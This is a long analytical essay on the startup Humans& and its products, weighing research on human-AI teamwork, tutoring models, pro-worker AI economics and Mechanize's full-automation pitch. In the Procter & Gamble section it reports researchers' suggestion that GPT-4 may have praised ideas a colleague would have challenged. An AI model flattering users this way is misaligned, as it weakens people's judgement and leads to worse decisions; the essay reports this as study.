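The human tutors in the transcripts scored 0.458 for appropriate scaffolding, 0.182 for appropriate rigor and 0.496 for avoiding too much help. But Ai2 had asked the teachers to look for moments when the tutoring could have gone better, which made the human tutors easier to beat. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model teaches better than people do.

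### Does it help tutors or take their work?

Ampersand Tutor augments the student if it works, because the student still does the maths and gets better at it, but for the tutor it looks more like automation. TutorMoments replaces the human tutor in a session with a model, and a high score means that the model behaved well.

A company that wanted to augment tutors could instead build a system like the one in *Tutor CoPilot* (2025), which advises human tutors during a lesson and leaves the teaching to them. The system costs about $20 per tutor per year. In a randomised trial, students whose tutors had it were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and students of lower-rated tutors were nine points more likely. The skill of judging when to help and when to hold back can therefore be built into a tool that assists tutors or one that replaces them.

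Many students have no tutor, so a model that teaches them replaces nobody. The risk of replacing tutors is greater in programmes like the one that supplied Ai2's transcripts, where schools already provide intensive human tutoring, mostly to students from poorer areas. A school with a tight budget might decide that software is good enough.

Schools might still need people to keep students motivated and accountable while the software teaches. *The Role of Human Support in Student Engagement with AI Tutoring Platforms* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) asks how best to deploy them for this. It calls the evidence that AI tutoring works "emerging (but mixed)" and points out that students have to use it consistently for it to have any effect, which has always been a problem in online learning.

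A human tutor in that arrangement complements the AI, since the software can't help a student who never opens it. But one adult can probably keep ten students at their screens, whereas a tutor teaches one at a time. The school could then teach ten times as many students with the same staff, or the same students with a tenth of the staff. The tutors who stayed would also spend less time on work that requires knowing mathematics, and they may not want that change.

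### The January promise and the October products

| January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI in group chats among colleagues, friends or communities | Boba, for personal and group chats |
| A model that asks when a request is unclear | Ampersand's reward can encourage this, and simulated users achieved more with it |
| Training that rewards results many steps later | Ampersand's long simulations, though the tutor's published scores come from five-turn sessions |
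| Technology that empowers workers | No product aimed mainly at a workplace |

Humans& has kept its technical work close to what it said it would do, and has moved quickly for a company that had about 20 staff in January.

Humans& pitched AI that augments workers, but Boba is for people's private lives and Ampersand Tutor is for students. Starting with individuals makes commercial sense because they can sign up without asking an IT department, while businesses already have AI from Microsoft and Slack. It also avoids the conflict that worried the company's critics. Someone who uses Boba to plan a holiday is both the user and the customer. At an insurance company, an adjuster would use the assistant but the insurer would buy it, and they may want different things from it.

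If an insurer put Ampersand in its claims chat, that conflict would return, because someone would have to decide whether the trainee's wish to learn matters as much as the director's wish to save money. Humans& could build concern for the trainee's learning into the model, which its reward allows, and not let customers switch it off. The company may still do so, since the v0.1 in the name suggests that it considers this an early version.

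No independent reviews or usage figures for Boba or Ampersand Tutor seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Nearly everything known about how well they work comes from the company that makes them and from tests in which models played all the human roles.

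## Experiments on people working with AI

Simulated users got more done with Ampersand, but that result doesn't show whether Peng was right that machines and humans are complementary. Other researchers have run hundreds of experiments on real people working with AI, and the answer depends a lot on what they compare the human-AI team with.

### Helping the person or beating both

Suppose an insurer takes 1,000 old flood claims for which it knows the right decision, and tries three ways of deciding them. (The figures are invented.)

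| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Adjuster alone | 70% |
| AI alone | 80% |
| Adjuster with the AI's advice | 76% |

With the AI's help, the adjuster gets six more claims in every hundred right, which researchers call *human augmentation*. *Human-AI synergy* is a stronger result, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. There is no synergy here, because the pair does no better than the AI alone, which gets 80% of claims right.

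An insurer that cared only about accuracy would notice that its adjusters make the AI worse, and would have a reason to do without them. So Peng's claim needs synergy if it is to give employers a reason to keep people. If the adjuster and the AI got 85% right together, dropping the adjuster would cost the insurer five points. (Whether five points are worth a salary is a question for economics.)

### The average team

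Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To put different tasks on one scale, they used a measure called Hedges' g:

g = (team's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation of the scores

This leaves out a small correction for sample size. By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Teams of a person and an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). On average, then, the experiments showed the same pattern as the table above.

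The result depended heavily on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both (0.46). When the AI was better, the team fell short of it (−0.54). One research group got both outcomes with the same set-up:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

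Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore an AI's advice. Someone who can hardly spot a fake hotel review can't tell when the AI is wrong about one either. This is awkward for Humans&, because as models improve, they will outperform people at more tasks, as the AI did with the hotel reviews.

However, these experiments are a limited guide to what Humans& has in mind. About 85% of the results came from tasks with fixed options, and the AI nearly always advised a person who then made the decision. When people created something open-ended, such as text or images, there was a hint of synergy (0.19), but this was based on only 34 results and could have been due to chance. Most of the AI systems were also older kinds than today's chatbots.

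Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they had AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53. This means that a typical person with AI would outscore about 70% of people without it, if scores follow a bell curve. Teams of people and AI again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a g of −0.35.

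That second figure rests on only 171 results, under 9% of the total, because few experimenters test the AI by itself. It shrinks to −0.20 without the most unusual experiments. The agents could also have misread papers. A model from a different AI lab rechecked the figures from 30 of them and found no errors, but that is a small sample. The agents accepted only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review is slow, so many of the experiments probably used models that were already a year or two old.

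One finding does support better-designed collaboration. Teams did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

### Learning when to trust it

The typical experiment in the 2024 review lasted a single session of about 30 decisions, and nobody told the participants whether they had been right. An adjuster who has used a tool for a year knows far more about its mistakes. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers behind the review and found that only 10 had given participants feedback. They then compared the synergy in experiments with and without it:

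| | Feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Experiments in which the AI explained its advice | +0.30 | −0.31 |

An explanation may make advice more persuasive whether or not the advice is right. People who get feedback can learn which explanations to trust.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where the team's leaders work, announced the results in October 2026. According to Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), the results suggest that the earlier verdict was "overly pessimistic". The evidence for this is thin, though it may well be true. The +0.30 comes from 24 results, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so it is compatible with no synergy. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about those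 10 papers could explain the difference. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that only such an experiment could establish the cause.

Learning also doesn't necessarily lead to synergy. In the three experiments with data on each decision, participants learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, if they had enough information to notice that it was better. Such learning would raise the insurer's team from 76% towards 80%, but an adjuster who has learned always to agree with the AI no longer contributes anything.

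People often get worse feedback in offices than in laboratories. An insurer soon hears about a claim it wrongly refused, because the homeowner complains, but it rarely hears about one it wrongly paid. The assistant can't supply the missing feedback by itself. Stefan Herzog, who led the reanalysis with Julian Berger, points out that a chatbot doesn't count as independent feedback because it can be wrong.

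Using AI may also weaken the skill people need to judge it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People with AI help did better while they had it. After about ten minutes the researchers took it away, and these people then did worse, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. Ten minutes on such tasks is very different from a year of work at an insurer. Still, if something similar happens at work, people will become less able to catch the AI's mistakes, and that ability is probably what made the bird-watching teams so good.

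### A working day at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (*Organization Science*, June 2026), studied a task closer to office work. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble each spent a day on product ideas for their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial employee, with or without GPT-4. Experts rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

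| | Average quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI | Share of proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. GPT-4 also provided some of the missing colleague's expertise. Without it, technical staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used it. Harik's remark that nobody accomplishes much alone seems less convincing if software can stand in for the other person.

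The table also allows a rough test of whether AI and a colleague are complements. They look like substitutes for average quality, since a second person added 0.24 without AI and only 0.02 with it. They look like complements for the best proposals, since a second person raised the chance of reaching the top 10% by 3.7 points without AI and by 7.3 points with it. With 550 proposals, either difference could be due to chance. If the differences are real, a company that needs one exceptional product may have more reason to keep two people on the task than a company that needs many adequate reports.

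People also seemed to help with choosing ideas. Everyone had to think of five ideas and develop one. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, while individuals and pairs with AI did so about 37% of the time. Picking at random would give 20%. The AI users still ended up with better ideas because all five were already better. The researchers suggest that the AI may have praised ideas that a colleague would have argued with. If so, a model trained to be a good colleague rather than an agreeable one might do better, which is close to what Humans& says it wants.

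The experiment included no proposals written by GPT-4 alone, so it can't show synergy. That comparison matters because in many of the proposals, more than three-quarters of the sentences came from the AI. GPT-4 was also far weaker than the models of December 2026.

### Agents that consult the user

In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) compared human-AI teams with an AI working alone. Of these experiments, theirs is the closest to the Humans& idea, and they thank Zelikman, among others, for his suggestions. They built a workspace where a person and an agent can edit the same document and message each other at any time. The agent had two extra actions, sending a message and waiting for the person. A fully autonomous version had neither and worked only from the original request.

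In the main test, 99 people worked with an agent based on GPT-4o in 150 sessions. They preferred the joint result to the autonomous agent's in 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of literature surveys.

This is decent evidence that consulting the user leads to better work than guessing, but how much the agent contributed is less clear. The participants were judging work they had helped to produce, and someone who hates early flights could say so only to the agent that asked. The experiment also didn't include people working alone, so, like the one at Procter & Gamble, it can't show synergy. In a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Collaborative Gym* (2026), Yijia Shao acknowledged that the gains might come from people doing a lot of the work. Shao's group has since found that results vary much more between the people who use agents than between the agents.

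Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the sessions with real people, such as agents not saying what they were doing while they worked. In 40% of these sessions, the agent lost track of the situation, for instance by repeating a question the person had already answered.

They also ran the tasks with simulated users, where the consulting agents often failed to finish within the 30-step limit. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the basic version completed 68% of its travel plans, against 99% for the autonomous agent. Real people always got a finished result, because they kept pushing for one. But the agents made similar kinds of mistakes in both settings, which modestly supports Humans&'s plan to train on simulated people. Shao's group also trains on simulated people, but tests the results with real people.

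GPT-4o is now out of date, but in June 2026 Shao said many of the problems still occurred with GPT-5.5. Shao explained that labs mostly train agents to complete tasks, whereas the best move in a team is sometimes to let the person do something. Shao is outside Humans&, but the company's own diagnosis is nearly the same.

The product around the model also matters. Members of the general public whom Shao's group paired with Anthropic's agents did significantly better with Cowork than with Claude Code, although both ran on the same model. Cowork doesn't require a command line, and it shows a checklist of what the agent has done. This comparison is better evidence than Anthropic's usage figures, which come from people who chose the product themselves.

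Working side by side also has drawbacks. Twenty professionals who tried two versions of the workspace mostly preferred the one that let them and the agent act at the same time. But in *Kolab* (2026), a set of screen recordings of professionals working with agents, satisfaction was lower when more went on at once. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) found, in 1,482 sessions with simulated people, that extra collaborators could lower performance when nobody had organised the team. A shared memory and a designated person to approve certain actions helped, most clearly in teams of three. An assistant for group chats would need similar measures.

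### When advice makes a team less accurate

Kong, Lyu and colleagues, most of them at MIT, published *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* in November 2026. The paper gives a mathematical account of why some teams gain and others lose when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an insurance policy covers a flood.

Suppose the adjuster and the AI have both read a report in which a builder wrongly blames the river. The adjuster concludes that the river was to blame, sees that the AI agrees, and becomes more confident. But the agreement adds very little evidence, because both opinions come from the same report. Treating shared evidence as if it were independent is called *correlation neglect*.

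In the model, each side adds up its evidence into a number, which is positive for yes and negative for no. Call the adjuster's number H and the AI's A. An adjuster who ignores the overlap says yes if

H + βA > 0

where β is trust in the AI. At β = 1 the AI's evidence counts in full, and at β = 0.5 it counts half. Let τ stand for the strength of each side's evidence and λ for the share of the AI's evidence that the adjuster already has. Either side alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The team is right with probability

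Φ( (τ_H + βτ_A) / √(2(τ_H + β²τ_A + 2βλτ_A)) )

The last term under the root is the penalty for double counting, and it grows with the overlap. The table applies the formula to an adjuster with τ_H = 1, who is right 76.0% of the time when working alone and trusts the AI fully.

| Strength of the AI's evidence | Overlap | AI alone | Adjuster with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 69.1% | 75.3% |
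| 0.5 | 20% | 69.1% | 79.2% |
| 2 | 20% | 84.1% | 86.2% |
| 4 | 20% | 92.1% | 91.6% |

When the weak AI's evidence largely overlaps with the adjuster's, its advice makes the adjuster slightly worse. An equally weak AI with new evidence adds three points. This is probably the best theoretical argument for Humans&'s approach, because a lab could improve a team by training its model to find what the person has missed, without making the model any more accurate.

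In the bottom row, the AI is so good that the adjuster's errors in combining the evidence outweigh the benefit of what the adjuster knows. Even an adjuster who allowed perfectly for the overlap would only raise the AI's 92.1% to about 92.3%.

Kong and colleagues checked the model against ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone and then saw an AI's response, and their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. But GPT-4o alone got 88.4% right, while workers using it got 85.1%. Workers using Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, got about 79% right, as did Llama alone.

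The workers gave GPT-4o only about a quarter of the weight it deserved (β = 0.285). When they disagreed with it, they followed it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right would have followed it 92% of the time and scored 87.7%. The team would therefore have done better if the workers had deferred more, but it still would not have outperformed GPT-4o alone.

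ChatBench doesn't test the warning about harmful advice. At the workers' level of trust, someone who ignored the overlap completely would be harmed only if it exceeded 1 − β/2, or about 86%. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, gives the example of a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. That could certainly happen, but here it follows from the theory, not the data.

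### If the AI is better alone

Most of the detailed evidence comes from old models. ChatBench and Collaborative Gym used GPT-4o or its contemporaries, Procter & Gamble's staff used GPT-4, and most of the AI in the 2024 review was older still. Newer models could change the results in either direction. They may communicate better, which would help teams, but they are also right more often on their own, which leaves less for a person to correct. Current models would probably get nearly all of the ChatBench questions right, so it would be hard for a team to match the AI's score unless the person didn't intervene.

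The results on preferences should hold up better as models improve, because no model, however good, can account for a traveller's dislike of early flights unless the traveller has told somebody. But this gives a lasting role to the traveller, not to the travel agent.

Private knowledge is a better hope for workers. The adjuster has been inside the house and may remember that this builder exaggerates. In the MIT model, this knowledge doesn't overlap with the AI's evidence, and it is valuable even when the AI is strong. But it stays valuable only while the AI can't get it another way, and an assistant with a good memory may gradually collect it.

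A person's contribution can also shrink while remaining important. In *Human Tool* (2026), the AI ran the work and called on people when it needed their judgement. Participants produced better results on a planning task and a creative one, and found the system easier to use. They no longer had to break up the task or keep track of progress. Many people would welcome that, but it puts the AI in charge, which fits poorly with a promise to empower workers.

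A person can take responsibility for a decision even when the machine is more accurate. A homeowner whose claim fails may want someone who can explain the decision and change it, and the law may require one. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, improving on the person alone is a sensible goal. Keeping a person in charge can still reduce accuracy. In the bottom row of the MIT table, letting the adjuster decide lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, or five more wrong decisions per thousand claims. An insurer might accept that in return for someone who notices the rare disastrous error, but an adjuster who approves whatever the AI proposes won't notice it and will only take the blame.

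## Pro-worker AI and the case for full automation: the economic test

If an adjuster and an AI make better decisions together than either would alone, the insurer has a reason to keep adjusters. How many it keeps and what it pays them depend on how rare their skill is once the AI is in use, and on whether a cheaper service brings in more work.

Three MIT economists published a framework for such questions a month after the Humans& launch. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". A tool that makes people faster or spares them dull work meets this definition only if it also makes their expertise more valuable.

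### Why scarcity matters

Expertise earns a high wage when a valuable task requires it and few people have it. Acemoglu and colleagues compare school crossing guards, who typically earn around $40,000 a year in the United States, with air traffic controllers, who earn about $145,000. Both stop vehicles from hitting people. But almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard within three days, while a controller needs years of training. A tool that let anyone direct aircraft would make controllers more productive and much cheaper to replace.

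The economists then imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics:

- The *Automator* watches through a helmet camera and tells an untrained person what to do.
- The *Assistant* needs a trained mechanic. It suggests tests and repairs, and fills in the paperwork.
- *Liftoff* teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field in which hardly anyone has the skills yet.

All three help keep the fleet running. The Automator would lower mechanics' pay even if airlines hired more of them, because the airlines would no longer need to pay for their training. The Assistant lets mechanics take on harder repairs, but novices can then compete for work that only veterans used to do. Liftoff makes mechanics more valuable without hurting other workers, since there are almost no spacecraft mechanics to undercut.

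### Five types of technology

| Type | What it does | Example | Good for workers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Makes workers better at tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Makes a machine better at what it already does | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Ambiguous |
| Automation | Moves a task from workers to machines | A robot that installs cables | No |
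| Expertise-levelling | Lets less expert workers do an expert's task | A clip-on device that reads blood oxygen | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating | Creates work that needs new expertise | Ethernet and fibre-optic networks | Yes |

"Labour-augmenting" is a technical term here and doesn't mean "good for workers". The two are confused often enough that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, now call uses of AI "complementary" rather than "augmentative". A company could therefore keep a promise to augment workers and still sell something whose effect on them is only ambiguous under the framework.

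New tasks are different because they add to the work that employers need people for. When offices began to install Ethernet, somebody had to plan and maintain the networks, and the people who learned how had a scarce skill that employers needed. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940.

New jobs don't always involve new expertise, though. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, but most were low-paid warehouse and delivery jobs that people can learn quickly. New work also doesn't necessarily go to the people who lost the old work. After 1980, automation mainly displaced factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required a degree.

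Even the "yes" in the last row applies only to a pure case. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that most real technologies combine several types, which makes the framework difficult to apply. The car, for example, created work for mechanics but ended it for many people who looked after horses. Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, shares their wish for technology that spreads its benefits widely, but remained unsure what "pro-worker AI" means.

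Some of their own examples support the complaint. They compare an assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results with the Amazon app that hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the two differ little as technology, but they consider only the first potentially pro-worker, because of what each employer intends. If intention makes the difference, nobody can tell from a model alone whether it is pro-worker. The framework is more useful for judging how a particular employer uses a tool.

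### Where Humans& fits

A collaboration assistant doesn't belong to a single type. In the insurer's group chat, it could be at least three:

- When it asks the adjuster what caused the flood, the team settles the claim faster. This is labour-augmenting.
- When it helps a trainee decide a claim that used to need an adjuster, it levels expertise. The trainee gains and the adjuster has a new competitor.
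- When it books the visits and chases the missing photographs, it automates the coordinator's work.

Of the mechanics' tools, it most resembles the Assistant, which Acemoglu and colleagues call "much closer to pro-worker AI" but stop short of calling fully pro-worker.

To qualify fully, it would have to help teams do something that nobody does now. After a regional flood, for example, adjusters might pool what they saw in 300 houses and advise the town on which streets to protect. This would take expertise that few adjusters have today, and an assistant that remembers every conversation would be well suited to helping them develop it.

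The company's training method does little to encourage the model to look for new kinds of work. Ampersand receives a reward when simulated people reach their goals, and people simulated from existing conversations will mostly want what people already want. None will ask for a job that doesn't exist yet. Humans& could add such goals to its simulations, but it would have to think of the new jobs first.

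The paper describes a more direct counterpart to Ampersand Tutor, an aid for teachers that would use short quiz results to work out what each pupil finds difficult and suggest groups and lesson plans, which the teacher could overrule. The economists think schools might then want *more* teachers, since small groups work better with more adults in the room. They contrast this aid with products designed to reduce the need for teachers. Ampersand Tutor could easily become one of those, because it teaches the pupil directly.

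### Ten workers and a faster tool

Augmentation can cut jobs. Suppose ten workers in an office each handle 100 cases a week, for a total of 1,000, and a new tool makes each of them 50% more productive. This is augmentation in the ordinary sense, because people still do all the work and are better at it. But each worker now handles 150 cases, so if the total stays at 1,000, the office needs only about 6.7 workers.

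A lower price may bring in more cases. The labour cost of a case falls to 1/1.5 of what it was, and suppose that the price falls in step. How strongly demand responds is its *elasticity*, e. At e = 1, for small changes, a 1% fall in price brings in about 1% more cases. The office then has 1,000 × 1.5^e cases a week, and the number of workers it needs is

1,000 × 1.5^e / 150 = 10 × 1.5^(e − 1)

| Elasticity (e) | Cases a week | Workers needed |
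|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 1,225 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 1,500 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1,837 | 12.2 |

Employment grows only if e is above 1. When e is below 1, a better tool eliminates more jobs. At e = 0.5, the office would need 8.2 workers with a tool that raised productivity by half, but 7.1 with one that doubled it. Humans& could therefore make its assistant a much better colleague and leave offices needing fewer workers.

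This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that wages are the only cost, that the tool is free, that the employer passes on the whole saving, and that wages, hours and the elasticity stay the same. Some of these assumptions make the result look better for workers. If wages make up only 40% of the price, the price falls by 13% instead of 33%. At e = 1.5 the office then needs 8.3 workers rather than 12.2, and it would add workers only if e exceeded 2.8. If the employer keeps the saving as profit, the price doesn't fall and the office needs only 6.7 workers, whatever the elasticity.

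If the office kept all ten workers, their pay would come under pressure instead. At e = 0.5, the office could sell 1,500 cases a week only by cutting the price by 56%, and the ten would have a third less money to share. The economists rate even a better cable stripper as ambiguous because the price of the work can fall faster than output rises.

The elasticity also differs between one firm and its whole trade. The first firm to adopt the tool can undercut its rivals and take their customers, so it may well hire while the trade sheds workers. Success stories from early adopters will therefore tend to make a tool look better for employment than it is.

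### Why the market may build too little of it

Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why companies may not buy many tools that make workers more valuable, even though such tools should also make money for the companies.

One is that employers care about their share of the proceeds as well as the total. Suppose a firm has $10 million a year to divide between its skilled workers and its shareholders. The workers get $6 million because the firm can't manage without them. Automation reduces the total to $9 million but cuts the wage bill to $4 million. The shareholders now get $5 million instead of $4 million, so they gain from a technology that made the firm less productive. (The figures are invented, but Acemoglu has published evidence with Pascual Restrepo that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.) A pro-worker tool has the opposite effect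 because it makes workers harder to replace.

Developers have their own reasons to favor automation. If customers want to cut costs, developers will build software that does so, and a company that has learned to make and sell such software tends to continue. Startups often follow the lead of large firms because they want to sell to them or be bought by them. The United States also taxes hiring people more heavily than buying software that does their work.

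The economists partly blame the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which they define as machines that exceed all human capabilities. In MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn’t just happen. Companies need to act*, Acemoglu calls this ambition "the enemy of pro-worker AI". Johnson gave MIT Sloan a more mundane explanation, that replacing people is "the path of least resistance" because it takes little imagination from managers.

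These explanations are plausible, but there is little evidence that investment in pro-worker AI is actually too low. Acemoglu and colleagues say that no authoritative estimates exist, and they rely on anecdotes and their own reading of the industry. They also acknowledge that pro-worker tools might simply be less profitable, though they doubt that this is the whole story. The $480 million that Humans& raised shows that investors will fund a pitch of this kind, but only sales to employers would show that the product has a market.

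### Mechanize and the opposite pitch

Mechanize, a San Francisco company founded in 2025, aims to "fully automate work," co-founder Tamay Besiroglu says in The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. He started the company with Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, who, like him, had been researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) measures the size of the opportunity by what people earn in total, around $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

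Mechanize builds simulated workplaces and sells them to AI labs, but doesn't train models itself. A lab puts a model into a simulation and gives it a task, such as adding a feature to a program or finding a bug. The simulation grades the result, and the grade becomes the reward in reinforcement learning. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, the company released a test in May 2026 that gives an agent 24 hours to write, from scratch, a program that imitates a Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. Peng objected to this kind of long unaided run at Anthropic.

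Humans& uses much the same technique. The main difference is that it rewards a model for helping simulated people. The similarity supports Peng's view that a lab can choose what to train for. It also means that either company could adopt the other's method without much difficulty.

Kevin Roose opened his June 2025 New York Times report on Mechanize (credited to him in The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible’*) with a remark that applies equally well to Humans&. In The Star's version, *This AI company wants to take your job*, he recalls that tech executives working on replacing people once "had the decency to lie about it". They used to tell him, "We're not automating workers, we're augmenting them."

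So the promise was already familiar seven months before Humans& made it. Roose may be unfair to some of those executives, who could have believed what they said about the weaker tools of the time. But if they did, that is more worrying for Humans&, because it suggests that sincere promises of augmentation didn't last once the tools improved.

### Is augmentation just a stage?

Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), argue in *The future of AI is already written* that AI helps workers today only because it can't yet do the whole job. In their example, a vacuum cleaner makes a person faster, but each room still needs a person in it, while a thousand robots that work by themselves can clean a thousand rooms with nobody else. The same limit applies in an office. If every claim needs an hour of an adjuster's attention, one adjuster can settle at most 40 claims in a 40-hour week,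 however fast the AI is. An employer that automates that hour too removes the limit, and its competitors would then have to follow.

The essay argues that nobody can prevent this, because inventors working separately often arrive at the same thing at the same time. In 1886, two men on opposite sides of the Atlantic each discovered the modern way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day. Societies that had never met each developed writing and bureaucracies. The founders conclude that technology follows a path set by physics and economic incentives, and that people can delay it but not redirect it.

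They also consider counterexamples. The United States held back nuclear power, but coal and gas could do the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. A ban on human cloning has held so far, but cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage. AI offers a large advantage quickly, so the founders expect that attempts to restrain it will fail. They add that people should be glad, because full automation could bring great abundance and medical cures that lengthen billions of lives.

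The argument about bottlenecks is strong. It explains why an employer might prefer a substitute even to a very good assistant, and Humans& has no obvious answer to it except that some work needs a person for other reasons. The historical argument is weaker. The example of Bell and Gray shows that somebody would have invented the telephone around 1876, but not whether human operators or machines would connect the calls. For decades both did. Machines eventually replaced the operators, which Mechanize could fairly count in its favour, but if augmentation is a passing stage that lasts 30 years, it will still cover most of a working life.

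The essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers, whose work Mechanize hopes to automate first. The advertisement is consistent with the essay's theory, since the founders expect AI to need people for a while.

Mechanize has done well in 2026. Ifeng reports that investors valued it at $500 million in April. By August, Google was in talks over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, although Mechanize had only about 35 people, according to Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (2026). Google wanted to license some of the technology and hire some of the staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). The talent deal went through, and Besiroglu has worked at Google DeepMind since August, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). The $1.5 billion figure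 comes from the negotiations, so the final price may differ.

Google was trying to improve its coding models and may not share the founders' wish to automate everything. But it was apparently willing to pay three times the April valuation for help in training agents to finish work alone, which fits what Acemoglu and colleagues say about developers' incentives.

### The case that direction is a choice

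The economists' best reply to Mechanize comes from the history of wages. If technology always led towards automation, labour's share of income should have been shrinking since the first cotton mills. Automation did hurt many workers in the early 19th century, when British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds. But wages eventually recovered, and in the United States labour's share rose during the first eight decades of the 20th century. In 2020 labour's share was also larger in rich, heavily automated regions than in poor ones, at 60.5% in Northern America and 43.4% in Northern Africa. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this mainly to new tasks, which created demand for human expertise about as fast as machines removed it.

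The balance can also shift the other way. In American manufacturing, labour's share fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016. Both periods had plenty of new technology, so the economists infer that the kind of technology matters, and that taxes, public spending and engineers' beliefs influence which kind people build.

They want governments to tax labour and software more evenly and to use their power as customers, not to ban automation, so the failure of past bans doesn't count against their proposals. American public insurance programmes pay for 43% of the country's health care, and taxpayers cover 92% of spending on schools. A government that asked for tools to help nurses and teachers would create a market for those tools, whatever Mechanize did. Drago makes a related reply to Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*, arguing that people can speed up some technologies relative to others even if they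 can't stop progress altogether.

Mechanize could answer that history is a poor guide. Earlier machines could do only certain tasks, which left the new ones to people. Ethernet, for example, created jobs because no machine could install it. A machine that can learn any task could learn the new ones too, so inventing new work would no longer help workers.

This main disagreement depends on how capable AI becomes. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AGI to be a long way off, though they can't rule it out. They argue that AI is usually more useful as a partner because an automated system has to be right nearly every time, while an assistant, like a stethoscope, can help without being infallible. This argument has lost some force since February, at least for work that a computer can check. Claude's largely autonomous 11-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem didn't need a mathematician to correct it along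 the way, because the proof checker rejected the mistakes. Nothing comparable checks whether an adjuster has read a distressed homeowner correctly, so the argument still holds for much expert work.

Neither side can show that it is right about the long run. The economists have the better case for the next few years, because even Mechanize expects people to remain useful for a while, and choices made now will affect who gains during that time.

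### Jobs in 2026

If employers were already replacing workers on a large scale, it should show up in payrolls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, which handles payroll for many American employers. They follow the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect.

They find no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6%. In the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, it rose by about 4%. (These are firms that stayed in business throughout, so they grew faster than the economy as a whole.)

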